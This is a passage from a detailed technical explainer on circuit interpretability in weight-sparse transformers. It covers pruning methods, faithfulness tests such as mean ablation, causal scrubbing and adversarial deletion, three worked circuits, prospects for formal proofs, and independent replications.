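Here xᵢ is the node's activation and x̄ᵢ is its average. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the τ values, to minimise

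task loss + c × (number of nodes kept).

Like an L0 penalty, this switch gives training no gradient to follow. The remedy is to use the hard switch when running the model but to pretend, when computing gradients, that it was a smooth curve:

ds/dτ ≈ q(1 − q)/T, where q = 1/(1 + e^(−τ/T)).

T sets how wide the curve is. At T = 1, where the search for good settings starts, this slope is between 0.20 and 0.25 for every allowed τ, so deleted nodes get almost as strong a signal as nodes still in the circuit. Suppose a node has τ = −0.02 and restoring it would lower the task loss by an estimated 0.003, based on the gradient. If c is 0.0001, that benefit is thirty times the penalty for keeping a node. Training therefore raises τ, and the node returns to the circuit once τ passes zero.

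The τ values start close to 0.1, so pruning begins with the whole model and removes nodes. Once the τ values have settled, a binary search finds the number of nodes needed to meet the target loss.

The pruning method is sensitive to its settings, so an automatic tuner searches for good ones separately for each model and task. Each search consists of 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, for a total of 5,120 runs per model across all 20 tasks. Gao and colleagues say that results are generally poor in the first rounds and improve dramatically by the end. "The smallest circuit" therefore means the smallest that this search found. Tuning each model separately makes the comparison between dense and sparse models fairer, since the dense ones don't have to use settings that suit the sparse ones. At every target loss, learned pruning found much smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranks nodes by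 their estimated effect on the loss.

One last adjustment makes the circuits look a little better than they otherwise would. Pruned models tend to be badly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Before measuring the loss, Gao and colleagues therefore fit a scale and a shift to the final scores:

score′ = a × score + b.

If the right answer's score always leads by 1, its probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31, well above the target. Doubling the scores raises the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, and cuts the loss to 0.13, which meets the target without any change to the circuit. One argument for this correction is that a pruned circuit may rank the answers correctly and only give the right one too little probability. However, Gao and colleagues say they are unsure whether the correction is principled.

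### Circuits about sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that join the remaining nodes. They average over the 20 tasks with the geometric mean, which keeps one huge circuit from dominating. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues compared a dense and a sparse model with about the same pretraining loss, pruning each to a range of target losses. Stricter targets required more edges in both models, and the researchers could make circuits as accurate as they liked by allowing more edges. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

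Matching the models on pretraining loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply from having learned less. The models aren't matched on size or compute. The sparse model has many more weights, counting the zeros, so the comparison shows what one gains by using the extra weights. Because the comparison involves only one pair of models, it can't show how much the ratio would vary between training runs, but ordinary variation seems unlikely to explain a factor of 16 that holds across the whole range of losses.

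Counting edges favours sparse models to some extent. If pruning a dense layer leaves 50 channels that feed 50 neurons, nearly all of the 2,500 possible connections between them count as edges. A sparse layer with the same number of nodes, in which each neuron reads from four channels, has only 200 edges, about a twelfth as many. Edges are still the right thing to count for a proof, because the proof has to bound each nonzero weight. But the ratio of 16 doesn't establish that a behaviour is confined to a smaller part of the network. The independent replication is better evidence for that, since it counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of its comparisons.

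The circuits' absolute sizes are less impressive than the ratio. In the sparse models that Gao and colleagues used to study scaling, the average circuit had several hundred to a few thousand edges at a loss of 0.15. The circuits they could explain completely were far smaller, partly because they picked simple cases and removed leftover nodes by hand.

### Deleting the circuit and deleting everything else

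Each pruned circuit is sufficient for its task at the target loss only because pruning removed and restored nodes until the circuit reached that loss. A search over so many nodes might find a set that gives the right answers through a computation the full model never uses.

Necessity is a more independent test, because pruning doesn't optimise for it. Gao and colleagues tested it by replacing each circuit's nodes with their averages and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance on the task collapsed, even though the circuits contain only a tiny fraction of the nodes. Removing larger circuits did slightly more damage. So the nodes that pruning selects matter to the full model, and the remaining nodes can't fully replace them.

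This still doesn't establish what the nodes do. If a circuit includes a channel that many behaviours rely on, deleting the circuit will ruin performance on the task whether or not the circuit explains it well. Even if a circuit passes both tests, a node may play one role in the full model and another in the pruned one. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports cases of this.

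Gao and colleagues chose mean ablation over activation patching, a popular alternative that replaces a node's activation with the one from the other member of the pair. In the task with sets and strings, both members use the same variable name, so patching leaves any node that carries the name unchanged and doesn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies it. Mean ablation removes everything that varies, including the name. Early experiments with patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

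Gao and colleagues also considered a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. It requires that an irrelevant node can be replaced with any value it takes on the pretraining data, not only its average, and that values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable. They say that their circuits don't fully meet this standard, and that in early tests the requirement for irrelevant nodes alone was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing activations to unusual values should hurt performance much more often than help it. This is plausible for nodes deleted at random, but less convincing when an optimiser chooses the nodes, because it can find the rare combinations of deletions that help.

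Even causal scrubbing is a weaker standard than proof. It samples values that the node really takes, while pessimal ablation assumes the worst case. Sparse training should make that worst case easier to compute, but Gao and colleagues did not compute it for any circuit.

### Sparser activations, and a second measure of simplicity

The final residual stream was more sparsely active in models with fewer nonzero weights or more weights in total, although Gao and colleagues did not directly train for this. The one-in-four limit applies to what layers read and write, not to the stream itself. Because values in the stream are rarely exactly zero, Gao and colleagues measured kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near the average and a few lie far from it. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, whereas a channel that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all others has a kurtosis of about 98.

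Such channels are usually easier to label, because an analyst can look at the few tokens where they are active. But a label may not be enough if the activation's strength also carries information. Gao and colleagues tested for this by restricting every node in a circuit to two values, one for "on" and one for "off", and measuring how much the task loss rose. Many circuits still worked. Others had nodes that seem understandable but need more than two values, such as one that takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

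The results were noisy, but they suggest a trade-off with circuit size, the main measure. For a given total number of weights, lowering L0 made circuits smaller but generally made them work less well with two-valued nodes. A sparser model may therefore have fewer connections to explain but carry more information in the strength of each activation. Widening the model at a fixed L0 improved both measures.

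## Three circuits read in full, and how far each is from a proof

A circuit with few edges can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues chose three that looked simple and tried to explain how they work. Each took about one working day of a researcher's time. They deleted leftover nodes by hand and changed activations to check what the remaining nodes do. They completely described how one model closes a string. For a larger model, they gave a simplified account of how it tells nested lists from flat ones and a rough sketch of how it remembers a variable's type. None of these is a proof, but the string circuit is simple enough to work out what a proof would still need.

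According to *circuit sparsity*, the notes released with the code, the string model has 118 million weights and the larger model has 475 million, including those that are zero. The string model is older, and its training differed slightly from the usual method by covering several levels of sparsity at once.

### Closing a string

Take this unfinished line of Python:

`print("Hello world`

The model has to choose between `")` and `')`. The bracket and quotation mark before `Hello` form a single token, `("`. The circuit carries information from that token to `world`, where the model makes its prediction:

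1. The embedding of `("` marks it as a double quotation mark in one residual channel. Single quotation marks have a different channel.
2. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to double marks and another to single ones, and both write to two further channels. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of mark, so it works as a quote detector. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it works as a quote-type classifier.
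3. At `world`, an attention head in layer 10 compares its query with the key of each token so far. The keys come from the quote detector and the query is nearly constant, so the head attends to `("` and mostly ignores the other tokens.
4. The head takes its values from the quote-type classifier. It therefore writes a "double" signal into channel 83 at `world`, which raises the score of `")`. If the string had opened with `('`, the signal would have had the opposite sign and raised the score of `')`.

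As an example with invented numbers, let d be 1 at a token with a double opening mark and s be 1 at a token with a single one, and let both be 0 everywhere else. The key is d + s and the value is d − s. If the query multiplies the key by 8, `("` gets a score of 8 and the other three tokens get 0. The head then gives `("` e⁸/(e⁸ + 3), or 99.9%, of its attention and outputs almost 1. With a single mark, it would output almost −1.

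Gao and colleagues drew the whole circuit, with every weight. It has nine edges, of which two lead into the neurons, four lead from the neurons to channels 460 and 985, and three belong to the attention head. It has 12 nodes, more than a reader would count from the steps above, because a write to a residual channel and a later read from it are separate nodes.

They also checked parts of this description on ordinary code. Channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, though they chose it as an especially clean example. Fixing the query at a constant raised the model's average loss by 0.000026 per token, while deleting the query raised it by 0.000147. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but a proof would have to account for the error.

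### Counting brackets by averaging

The larger model's task is to close a list with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. For example, it should output `]]` after `values = [[5, 3`. If another row followed, the text would normally continue with `],`, which is a separate token from `]`.

The model doesn't keep a running count. The embedding of `[` writes to three residual channels, and a value channel in layer 2 adds them up to detect open brackets. The attention head that uses this value channel has a query close to zero and the same key at every token, so all the attention scores are about equal. Its output is therefore the average of the bracket detector over the whole context:

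average ≈ (number of open brackets)/(number of tokens).

The head writes this average into channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues label "nesting depth". A head in layer 4 then turns the depth into a yes-or-no answer. This head uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink. If the depth is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs little. If the depth is high enough, the other attention scores exceed the sink's, and the head writes a signal for `]]` into channel 1079.

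Suppose the context has 20 tokens, so that the average is 0.05 for a flat list and 0.10 for a nested one. Let the attention score be 200 times the average at every token, and let the sink be 18. For the flat list, the 20 real tokens together get

20e¹⁰/(e¹⁸ + 20e¹⁰) = 0.7%

of the attention. For the nested list, the score is 20 instead of 10, and they get 99.3%. A twofold difference in the average has become a nearly all-or-nothing signal.

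### Two ways to fool the bracket counter

An average over the whole context includes brackets that have nothing to do with the list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would mislead the model, and tried this:

`# Don't get distracted: [`
`values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12`

The list is flat, but the model closed it with `]]`. With two open brackets in the context, the average is the same as for a nested list of the same total length.

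Gao and colleagues also predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Adding elements increases the number of tokens, n, but leaves the number of open brackets at two, so the average falls in proportion to 1/n. In the example with invented numbers, a nested list in a context of 40 tokens has an average of 0.05, the same as the flat list in a context of 20. When they lengthened nested lists to about 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 fell by more than half, and the unpruned model came to prefer `]`, the wrong answer.

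Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. This shared failure is weaker evidence that dense models also take an average, since they may fail on the same lists for another reason, such as because their training data contained few long nested lists.

For the sparse model, these predictions are better evidence than the pruning results, because nobody optimised the circuit to predict which wrong answers the model would give. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* gives reasons to doubt that pruned circuits always match the full model.

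The averaging account also limits what anyone could prove about this model. A fixed threshold can separate one bracket from two only over about a twofold range of context lengths. With the invented numbers, the mechanism handles both kinds of list correctly in contexts of 13 to 27 tokens. It treats flat lists as nested below that range, and nested lists as flat above it. The real limits are different, but the claim that the model closes every nested list correctly is false, so no proof of it can exist. A provable claim would have to specify the context length and exclude stray brackets.

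The description is also less complete than the one for strings. Gao and colleagues left out a later attention layer that also writes to the depth channel, and a final MLP that strengthens the signal for `]]`. They compensated by scaling up two activations, arguing that the omitted parts mostly repeat what the circuit already does. Replacing the later attention layer's contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of the earlier one increased the average loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. The corresponding increases for the MLP were 0.000058 and 0.000269. The argument is convincing for most of each part's effect, but about a fifth remains unexplained. They also note that rescaling can hide superposition.

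### Remembering whether a variable is a set or a string

In the third task, code sets `current` to either `set()` or `""`, and `current` appears again several lines later. The model should continue with `.add` if `current` is a set and `+=` if it is a string.

This is harder than it sounds because attention can't use information from later tokens. The first `current` comes before `set()`, so it can't contain the type. The `set()` token does contain the type, but on its own it doesn't indicate which variable has that type.

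The model appears to solve this in two copying steps. A head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the name `current` to the `set()` token. When the variable appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query, finds the matching name stored at `set()`, and copies the type to the final token.

Gao and colleagues present this circuit more cautiously than the other two and provide only a rough diagram of it. The variable is called `current` in every example of this version of the task, so success doesn't show that the circuit can distinguish two variables with different names.

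### The other connections of the same parts

In principle, one could find circuits in a weight-sparse transformer without any examples of a task, by labelling each node and following its few edges. To judge how realistic this is, Gao and colleagues counted every edge attached to the parts they had described:

| Circuit | Parts described | All edges on those parts | Could one trace it without task data? |
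|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | They are optimistic |
| Bracket depth | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 on parts left out of the description | Probably difficult |
| Set or string | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

A person could check 41 edges in an afternoon and discard the 32 that are unrelated to closing strings. With 1,500 edges, they would hardly know where to start without a task to indicate which ones matter. Labels for the nodes would help, and Gao and colleagues found that even randomly chosen nodes are somewhat interpretable. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, has published automatically generated labels for the Python model's neurons and residual channels, with a warning that the work isn't fully validated.

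The larger counts are the relevant ones for a proof, because an edge that looks unrelated to a task can still change the activation of a node the task depends on.

### Features that carry information in their strength

If the strength of a node's activation has no effect, a proof only has to consider two cases for that node, on and off. Many circuits still work when their nodes are limited to two values, but the depth channel can't work this way in general, because its strength distinguishes one level of nesting from two. Channel 83 in the string circuit needs only two states for its task, but it has three on ordinary code because it is near zero outside strings. Some attention keys rise steadily through the text so that a head attends more to recent tokens, which gives every position its own value.

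People can understand all of these, but each makes a proof longer. For a node with a continuous strength, the proof has to carry a range of possible values from layer to layer, and that range can widen at each layer.

### What a proof about strings would still need

Suppose someone wanted to prove that the model prefers `")` to `')` whenever the string opened with `("`. The lead of the right answer is

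lead = c(pv + Σ pⱼvⱼ) + R.

Here p is the share of the head's attention on the opening quotation mark, and v is the value at that token. pⱼ and vⱼ are the shares and values for the other tokens, c measures how strongly the head's output favours `")`, and R is the effect of everything outside the circuit. The nine edges explain why cpv is positive, but a proof has to show that the whole sum is positive for every input it covers.

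A proof therefore needs an exact rule for which inputs it covers. One candidate is `print`, then `("` or `('`, then any ten tokens without a quotation mark. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so this rule covers up to about 10³³ prompts, far too many to run one by one. The rule excludes later quotation marks because they could interfere with the first. In `print("call f('x`, for example, the tokens `("` and `('` would both activate the quote detector, and their values would have opposite signs. The circuit's nine edges don't favour the earlier token, so the two signals might cancel.

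The proof also has to limit the attention paid to other tokens. This model has no attention sink, so the shares always add up to one. If every other token scores at least g below the quotation mark, and there are n of them, then

p ≥ 1/(1 + ne⁻ᵍ).

With 250 other tokens and a gap of 8, p is at least 92%. The other tokens' values would then have to average about twelve times the size of v, with the opposite sign, to cancel the signal. With a gap of 4, the lower bound on p falls to 18%, and an average about a fifth the size of v would be enough to cancel it. Proving the gap requires an upper limit on the quote detector at every token that isn't an opening quotation mark, which means accounting for every layer before layer 10 that writes to channel 985.

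Normalisation makes that gap harder to guarantee because the model divides the residual stream by its root mean square, which depends on all the channels. If activity unrelated to quotation marks doubled the root mean square at `("`, the key there would halve and a gap of 8 would shrink to 4. The proof must also show that the quote detector and the quote-type classifier are always among the quarter of values that the layer reads.

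That leaves R, the effect of every edge outside the circuit. Mean ablation tests only one value for each node outside the circuit, whereas a proof must cover the worst case. Sparsity should help, because each token's score depends on relatively few channels, and a channel matters only if its weights for `")` and `')` differ. For example, if 12 other channels have weights that differ by 0.1 and activations that never exceed 2 in size, they can change the lead by at most 12 × 0.1 × 2 = 2.4. Proving the limit of 2 is the difficult part, since it depends on all the layers below. This would still compare only two tokens, and proving that `")` is the model's prediction requires comparing it with all 2,047 others.

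Hadad and colleagues have written down a suitable standard for the parts outside a circuit. In simplified form, a circuit C of a network f meets it on an input x if

‖f_C(x, rest = α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the rest of the network can produce on a stated region of inputs.

Replacing nodes with their averages checks a single α, while this definition covers every α that can occur in the region. It is less pessimistic than giving each node its own worst value, because it includes only combinations of activations that can occur together. To check it, Hadad and colleagues join two copies of the network. One copy processes any input from the region and supplies α, while the other runs the circuit on x. A formal verifier then bounds the difference in output. So far they have certified circuits only in image models, where the region consists of small changes to pixels. Text changes one whole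 token at a time, so a proof about strings would need a different kind of region.

The other two circuits are further from a proof. For bracket depth, a proof would have to show that the averaging head's scores stay nearly equal and that the omitted layers never push the depth across the threshold. For sets and strings, the second head depends on what the first one copied, so any uncertainty about the first head's attention carries over into the second head's scores.

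### The closest existing results

Nobody seems to have published a formal bound on the behaviour of a weight-sparse transformer. The closest work is *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), which used an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

Somani started from Gao and colleagues' quote and bracket circuits but didn't give them to the solver directly. According to *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), an earlier description of the project, the method first trains a small ReLU network to match the circuit on every short sequence, typically 5 to 10 tokens long, from a small alphabet. It then searches for a short program that does the same thing, and the solver checks whether the program and the ReLU network always agree.

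For brackets, the solver proved that the program and the circuit's ReLU copy agree on short sequences. The proof doesn't cover the transformer that the circuit came from. For quotation marks, the solver found a counterexample in which a double quotation mark has an exclamation mark on either side. The program chose a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its ReLU copy chose a single one. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' description, because their circuit looks for `("` as one token, and a lone quotation mark is a different token. But it shows why the set of inputs has to be exact.

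Somani's strongest result is for a dense model about the size of GPT-2, which he changed considerably to make it provable. He used attention and activation functions that are easier to write as exact conditions, and removed normalisation by fine-tuning, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. He also replaced the part of one attention head that decides where to attend with a short program. The resulting circuit runs from the embedding through the first MLP and that head to the output, much like the string circuit in the sparse model. Its three edges each join whole components of the network, so their number isn't comparable with Gao and colleagues' nine single weights.

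The verifier took 67 seconds to prove that this circuit chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Somani acknowledges that running the prompts would have shown this too. The proof also shows that each choice stays the same if every channel of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01, a range that includes infinitely many cases. It doesn't cover other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list.

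Proving something about the circuit also doesn't prove it about the full model. Before he installed the program, Somani deleted the two attention heads that his search had selected for the quote task, and the full model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly by another route. He had also tried to find exact circuits without altering the model, but a 17-edge circuit for quotation marks got one of 512 new prompts wrong, and the bracket circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani suggests starting from a weight-sparse model to see whether exact circuits then require fewer changes.

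## Independent tests of the circuits and the weights

Two independent studies have tested whether sparse models are as readable as they look. Jacob Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' pruning experiments on models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits in most comparisons, but the circuits often didn't match how the full model works. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, published in July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain individual weights, without pruning. They found reliable explanations for 10 to 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in two sparse models and for hardly any in two dense ones.

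### Smaller circuits on short stories

Drori's transformers have only two layers, and the tasks are in English instead of Python:

| Task | Example | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "when rita went home, she" | The gender of the name |
| Indirect object | "when leo was at the store, mia urged him" | The gender of the first name |
| End of sentence | "do you like it?" | Whether the sentence is a question |

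On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. Drori used only sentences whose ending the dense model predicted confidently, which may have favoured the dense model on this task.

The sparse circuits also looked interpretable. The circuit for questions has to distinguish "do you" from "you do", which contain the same words. Its attention head takes a positive value from question words such as "do" and a negative value from pronouns, and attends more to earlier tokens. For example, if the first word gets 60% of the attention and the second gets 40%, with values of +1 for "do" and −1 for "you", the head outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 for "do you" and −0.2 for "you do". The real attention only roughly follows this pattern, so Drori suspects this explanation is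 incomplete.

### Circuits that don't match the full model

Drori then looked for cases where pruning produces a convincing circuit that misdescribes the model. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this, since "when leo went home, is" is not English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct word.

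This is possible because the model represents gender, and every node that affects the output raises the scores of some words and lowers those of others. A search only has to find a combination that happens to favour the required words, and in a model with 10,000 nodes there are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit's size is some evidence of whether it is genuine. But for an unfamiliar behaviour, nobody knows in advance how large a genuine circuit should be.

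In another case, the circuit leaves out an important step. When the full model chooses a pronoun, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit keeps the head but none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Averaging over six tokens, for example, gives a sixth of the name's value, which still has the right sign. A reader of the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name, although the full model clearly does locate it.

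Some nodes also changed meaning. One node is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Deleting a single input could produce this change. For example, if the node receives +1 from one source on every name and −1 from another source on female names, its total is +1 for male names and 0 for female names. Without the first source, the totals become 0 and −1. This change is fairly mild, because the difference between male and female names stays the same and later nodes can still use it.

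Drori's other two examples are more serious, because the nodes can't have the same function in the pruned circuit and the full model. In the pruned indirect-object circuit, a node's activation at the last token depends on the gender of the first name, and the circuit uses it to choose the pronoun. In the full model, its activation at that token doesn't depend on the first name. Similarly, a node that detects questions in a pruned circuit doesn't distinguish questions from statements in the full model.

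The most informative test used prompts outside the pruning data. In the indirect-object examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right pronoun: match the first name's gender, or choose the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model chose the right pronoun on 81% of these prompts, compared with 89% when the genders differed, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone.

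Drori pruned this model 100 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender, which is what the wrong rule predicts. Other circuits behaved quite differently on these prompts, even though all 77 met the same loss target.

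The examples could be at fault, since they don't distinguish the two rules. Gao and colleagues' string task avoids this problem because the two prompts in each pair differ only in the opening quotation mark. Gao and colleagues also correctly predicted some of the full model's mistakes from its bracket circuit, the kind of test that many of Drori's circuits failed. But a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour can't anticipate every rule that would fit the examples, so a low loss on them isn't enough to show that a circuit is faithful.

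### How normalisation amplifies a weak circuit

Pruned circuits can also benefit from normalisation, which divides the model's activations by their typical size. Suppose four nodes each add 0.5 to a channel that favours the right answer, for a total of 2. If the root mean square of the whole residual stream is 4, normalisation reduces this signal to 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the four nodes and deletes most other activity, the root mean square might fall to 0.5. Normalisation would then raise the remaining signal from 0.5 to 1, doubling the circuit's effect on the answer even though pruning removed three-quarters of the original signal.

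Drori found that the final residual stream was smaller in pruned models. To remove the advantage this gave them, Drori ran the full model on each batch, recorded the numbers it divided its activations by, and made the pruned model divide by the same numbers. Reaching a given loss then took much larger circuits.

Freezing normalisation didn't consistently make the circuits more faithful. On the indirect-object task, it helped circuits from a model with 3,072 residual channels handle names of the same gender, but it made circuits from a model with 1,024 channels worse. Drori still considers freezing the right choice in principle. The mixed result may partly reflect luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs. Freezing also doesn't fix the other problems, since a search can still choose deletions whose effects happen to cancel.

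### How far the criticism reaches

Drori replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits in nearly every comparison, but now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Some of the failures may come from the use of zero. An average preserves the constant part of a node's output but still removes whatever varies with the input, so the other nodes may not keep their functions.

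The choice of ablation method can also affect comparisons between models. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning 90% of an image model's weights increased the size of its circuits, as a share of all nodes, by 1.46 percentage points under mean ablation. When deleted nodes took values from other images instead, the increase was only 0.18 points and not clearly different from zero.

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that sparse training is. The experiments on small models and three tasks support this narrower claim well, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that a low loss and a small circuit don't guarantee faithfulness. The experiments don't show how often Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure and write that full confidence will require some variant of causal scrubbing.

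A better measure is hard to design. Drori ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was deleted from the full model, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they keep activations within their usual range, much as a constant would. If so, it may be reasonable to leave them out of an explanation.

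### Stricter ways to test what a circuit leaves out

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* sets out the stricter standard that Gao and colleagues' circuits don't fully meet. Under this standard, an explanation is a claim about which activations can be replaced with others without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers test the claim by making such replacements at random and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

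The replacement values are ones the model really produces, so they keep the residual stream closer to its usual size than zeros do. This makes it harder for a circuit to benefit from normalisation. However, the test can't detect an explanation that includes too much. An explanation in which every node is relevant and every difference is meaningful permits no replacements, so it passes without explaining anything. The test therefore also needs a penalty on the size of the explanation.

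Another remedy is to stop deleting everything outside the circuit at once. Suppose two parts outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3 to the right answer's score. Deleting both changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but deleting either one alone changes the score by 3. A stricter test therefore requires the answer to survive the deletion of any subset of the supposedly irrelevant parts. In the version that allows partial deletion, each part i is multiplied by

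mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ, where rᵢ can be anything from 0 to 1.

If the part belongs to the circuit, gᵢ is 1 and the part stays fully on. Otherwise, gᵢ is 0 and the part can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. A test can draw the r values at random or set them with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for values that make the answer as wrong as possible.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tried this on a dense language model with 67 million parameters, whose weight matrices they had split into simple parts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the parts responsible in two ways. A search that simply deleted everything outside the circuit kept 6 parts, and a search that also had to withstand random and adversarial deletion kept 150. These are the probabilities of "her" for each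 circuit:

| Treatment of the other parts | 6-part circuit | 150-part circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all of them | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Delete random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Let the adversary choose | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit does better than the full model under ordinary deletion, which is a warning sign. It keeps parts that favour "her" but omits those that suppress competing words. When the adversary restores some of the parts that support those words, the probability of "her" drops sharply. Even the larger circuit is somewhat incomplete, since its probability for "her" falls to 0.443.

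A second example closely resembles Drori's missing attention pattern. After `< u , v`, the full model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547, and deleting a few attention parts in one layer reduces this to 0.015. But when Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the same parts from a circuit and switched off everything outside it, the probability stayed at about 1. Ordinary deletion therefore made the parts look unnecessary, although the full model depends on them. The researchers think this problem probably affects most research that finds circuits by learning which parts to delete.

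Random deletion also missed the weakness of the six-part circuit. This can happen because the effects of random deletions mostly cancel. Suppose 100 parts outside the circuit each change a score by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Deleting a random amount of each typically changes the total by about 0.3. An adversary can delete all 50 parts that raise the score and keep the 50 that lower it, which changes the total by 5. Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the same work with a research programme called MATS, reports in the appendices that decompositions trained only against random deletion could do worse than chance when an adversary chose the deletions.

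A test that gives the adversary complete freedom is too strict, however, because the adversary can add up random noise from parts that do nothing useful. Suppose a faithful explanation omits 10,000 parts, each of which randomly raises or lowers the score by 0.001 on each input. For any single input, the adversary can delete the roughly 5,000 parts that happen to help, which lowers the score by 5. The explanation then fails the test even though it omits nothing meaningful.

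One way to restrict the adversary is to make it choose the same deletions for a whole batch of inputs. In this example, the best shared set of deletions for 100 inputs lowers the score by only about 0.4 on average, because a part that helps on one input often hurts on another. The adversary can still expose two parts that cancel each other on every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strong an adversary an explanation should have to withstand. Their own decomposition holds up moderately well when the adversary takes 20 optimisation steps but fails completely at 160. They suggest requiring an explanation to survive the deletions that researchers would realistically want to make.

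This is the same difficulty that small leftover weights create for a proof. Pessimal ablation assumes the worst possible values for everything unexplained, whereas an adversary searches for such values. The adversary may miss a harmful combination that exists, so a circuit can pass this test and still have no useful guarantee. Weight-sparse models should have an advantage, since a weight of exactly zero gives the adversary nothing to exploit. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between sparse and dense models using adversarial pruning, so it's unclear how much of the sixteenfold difference in circuit size would remain.

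### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid most of these problems because they remove only one weight and leave the rest of the model intact. They ask when a weight matters across all the text the model handles, without first choosing a task. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at every token. Collect the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
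2. Show these places to a large language model and have it write 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to predict where the weight matters. One function might return "true" whenever the current token is `import` or `from`.
3. Score each function and keep the best.
4. Test that function on text that the language model has not seen.

To score a function, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the function returns "true". If L₀ is the model's normal loss, L₋ is its loss without the weight, and L_f is its loss with the weight restored in those places, then

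recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀).

They calculate a second number, the inverse, in the same way, but restore the weight only where the function returns "false". The final score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. A weight counts as interpretable if this score is at least 0.75 and the function returns "true" for no more than half of all tokens.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it only at digits lowers the loss to 2.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere except at digits gives 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. The limit on how often a function can return "true" matters because a function that always returned "true" would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything about the weight. A function that picks half of all tokens at random would score about 0.5, well below the threshold.

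They applied the procedure to weights in the MLP layers of four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model, one of Drori's sparse models, a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's sparse one, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. These are the percentages of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | One sample of new text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
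| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

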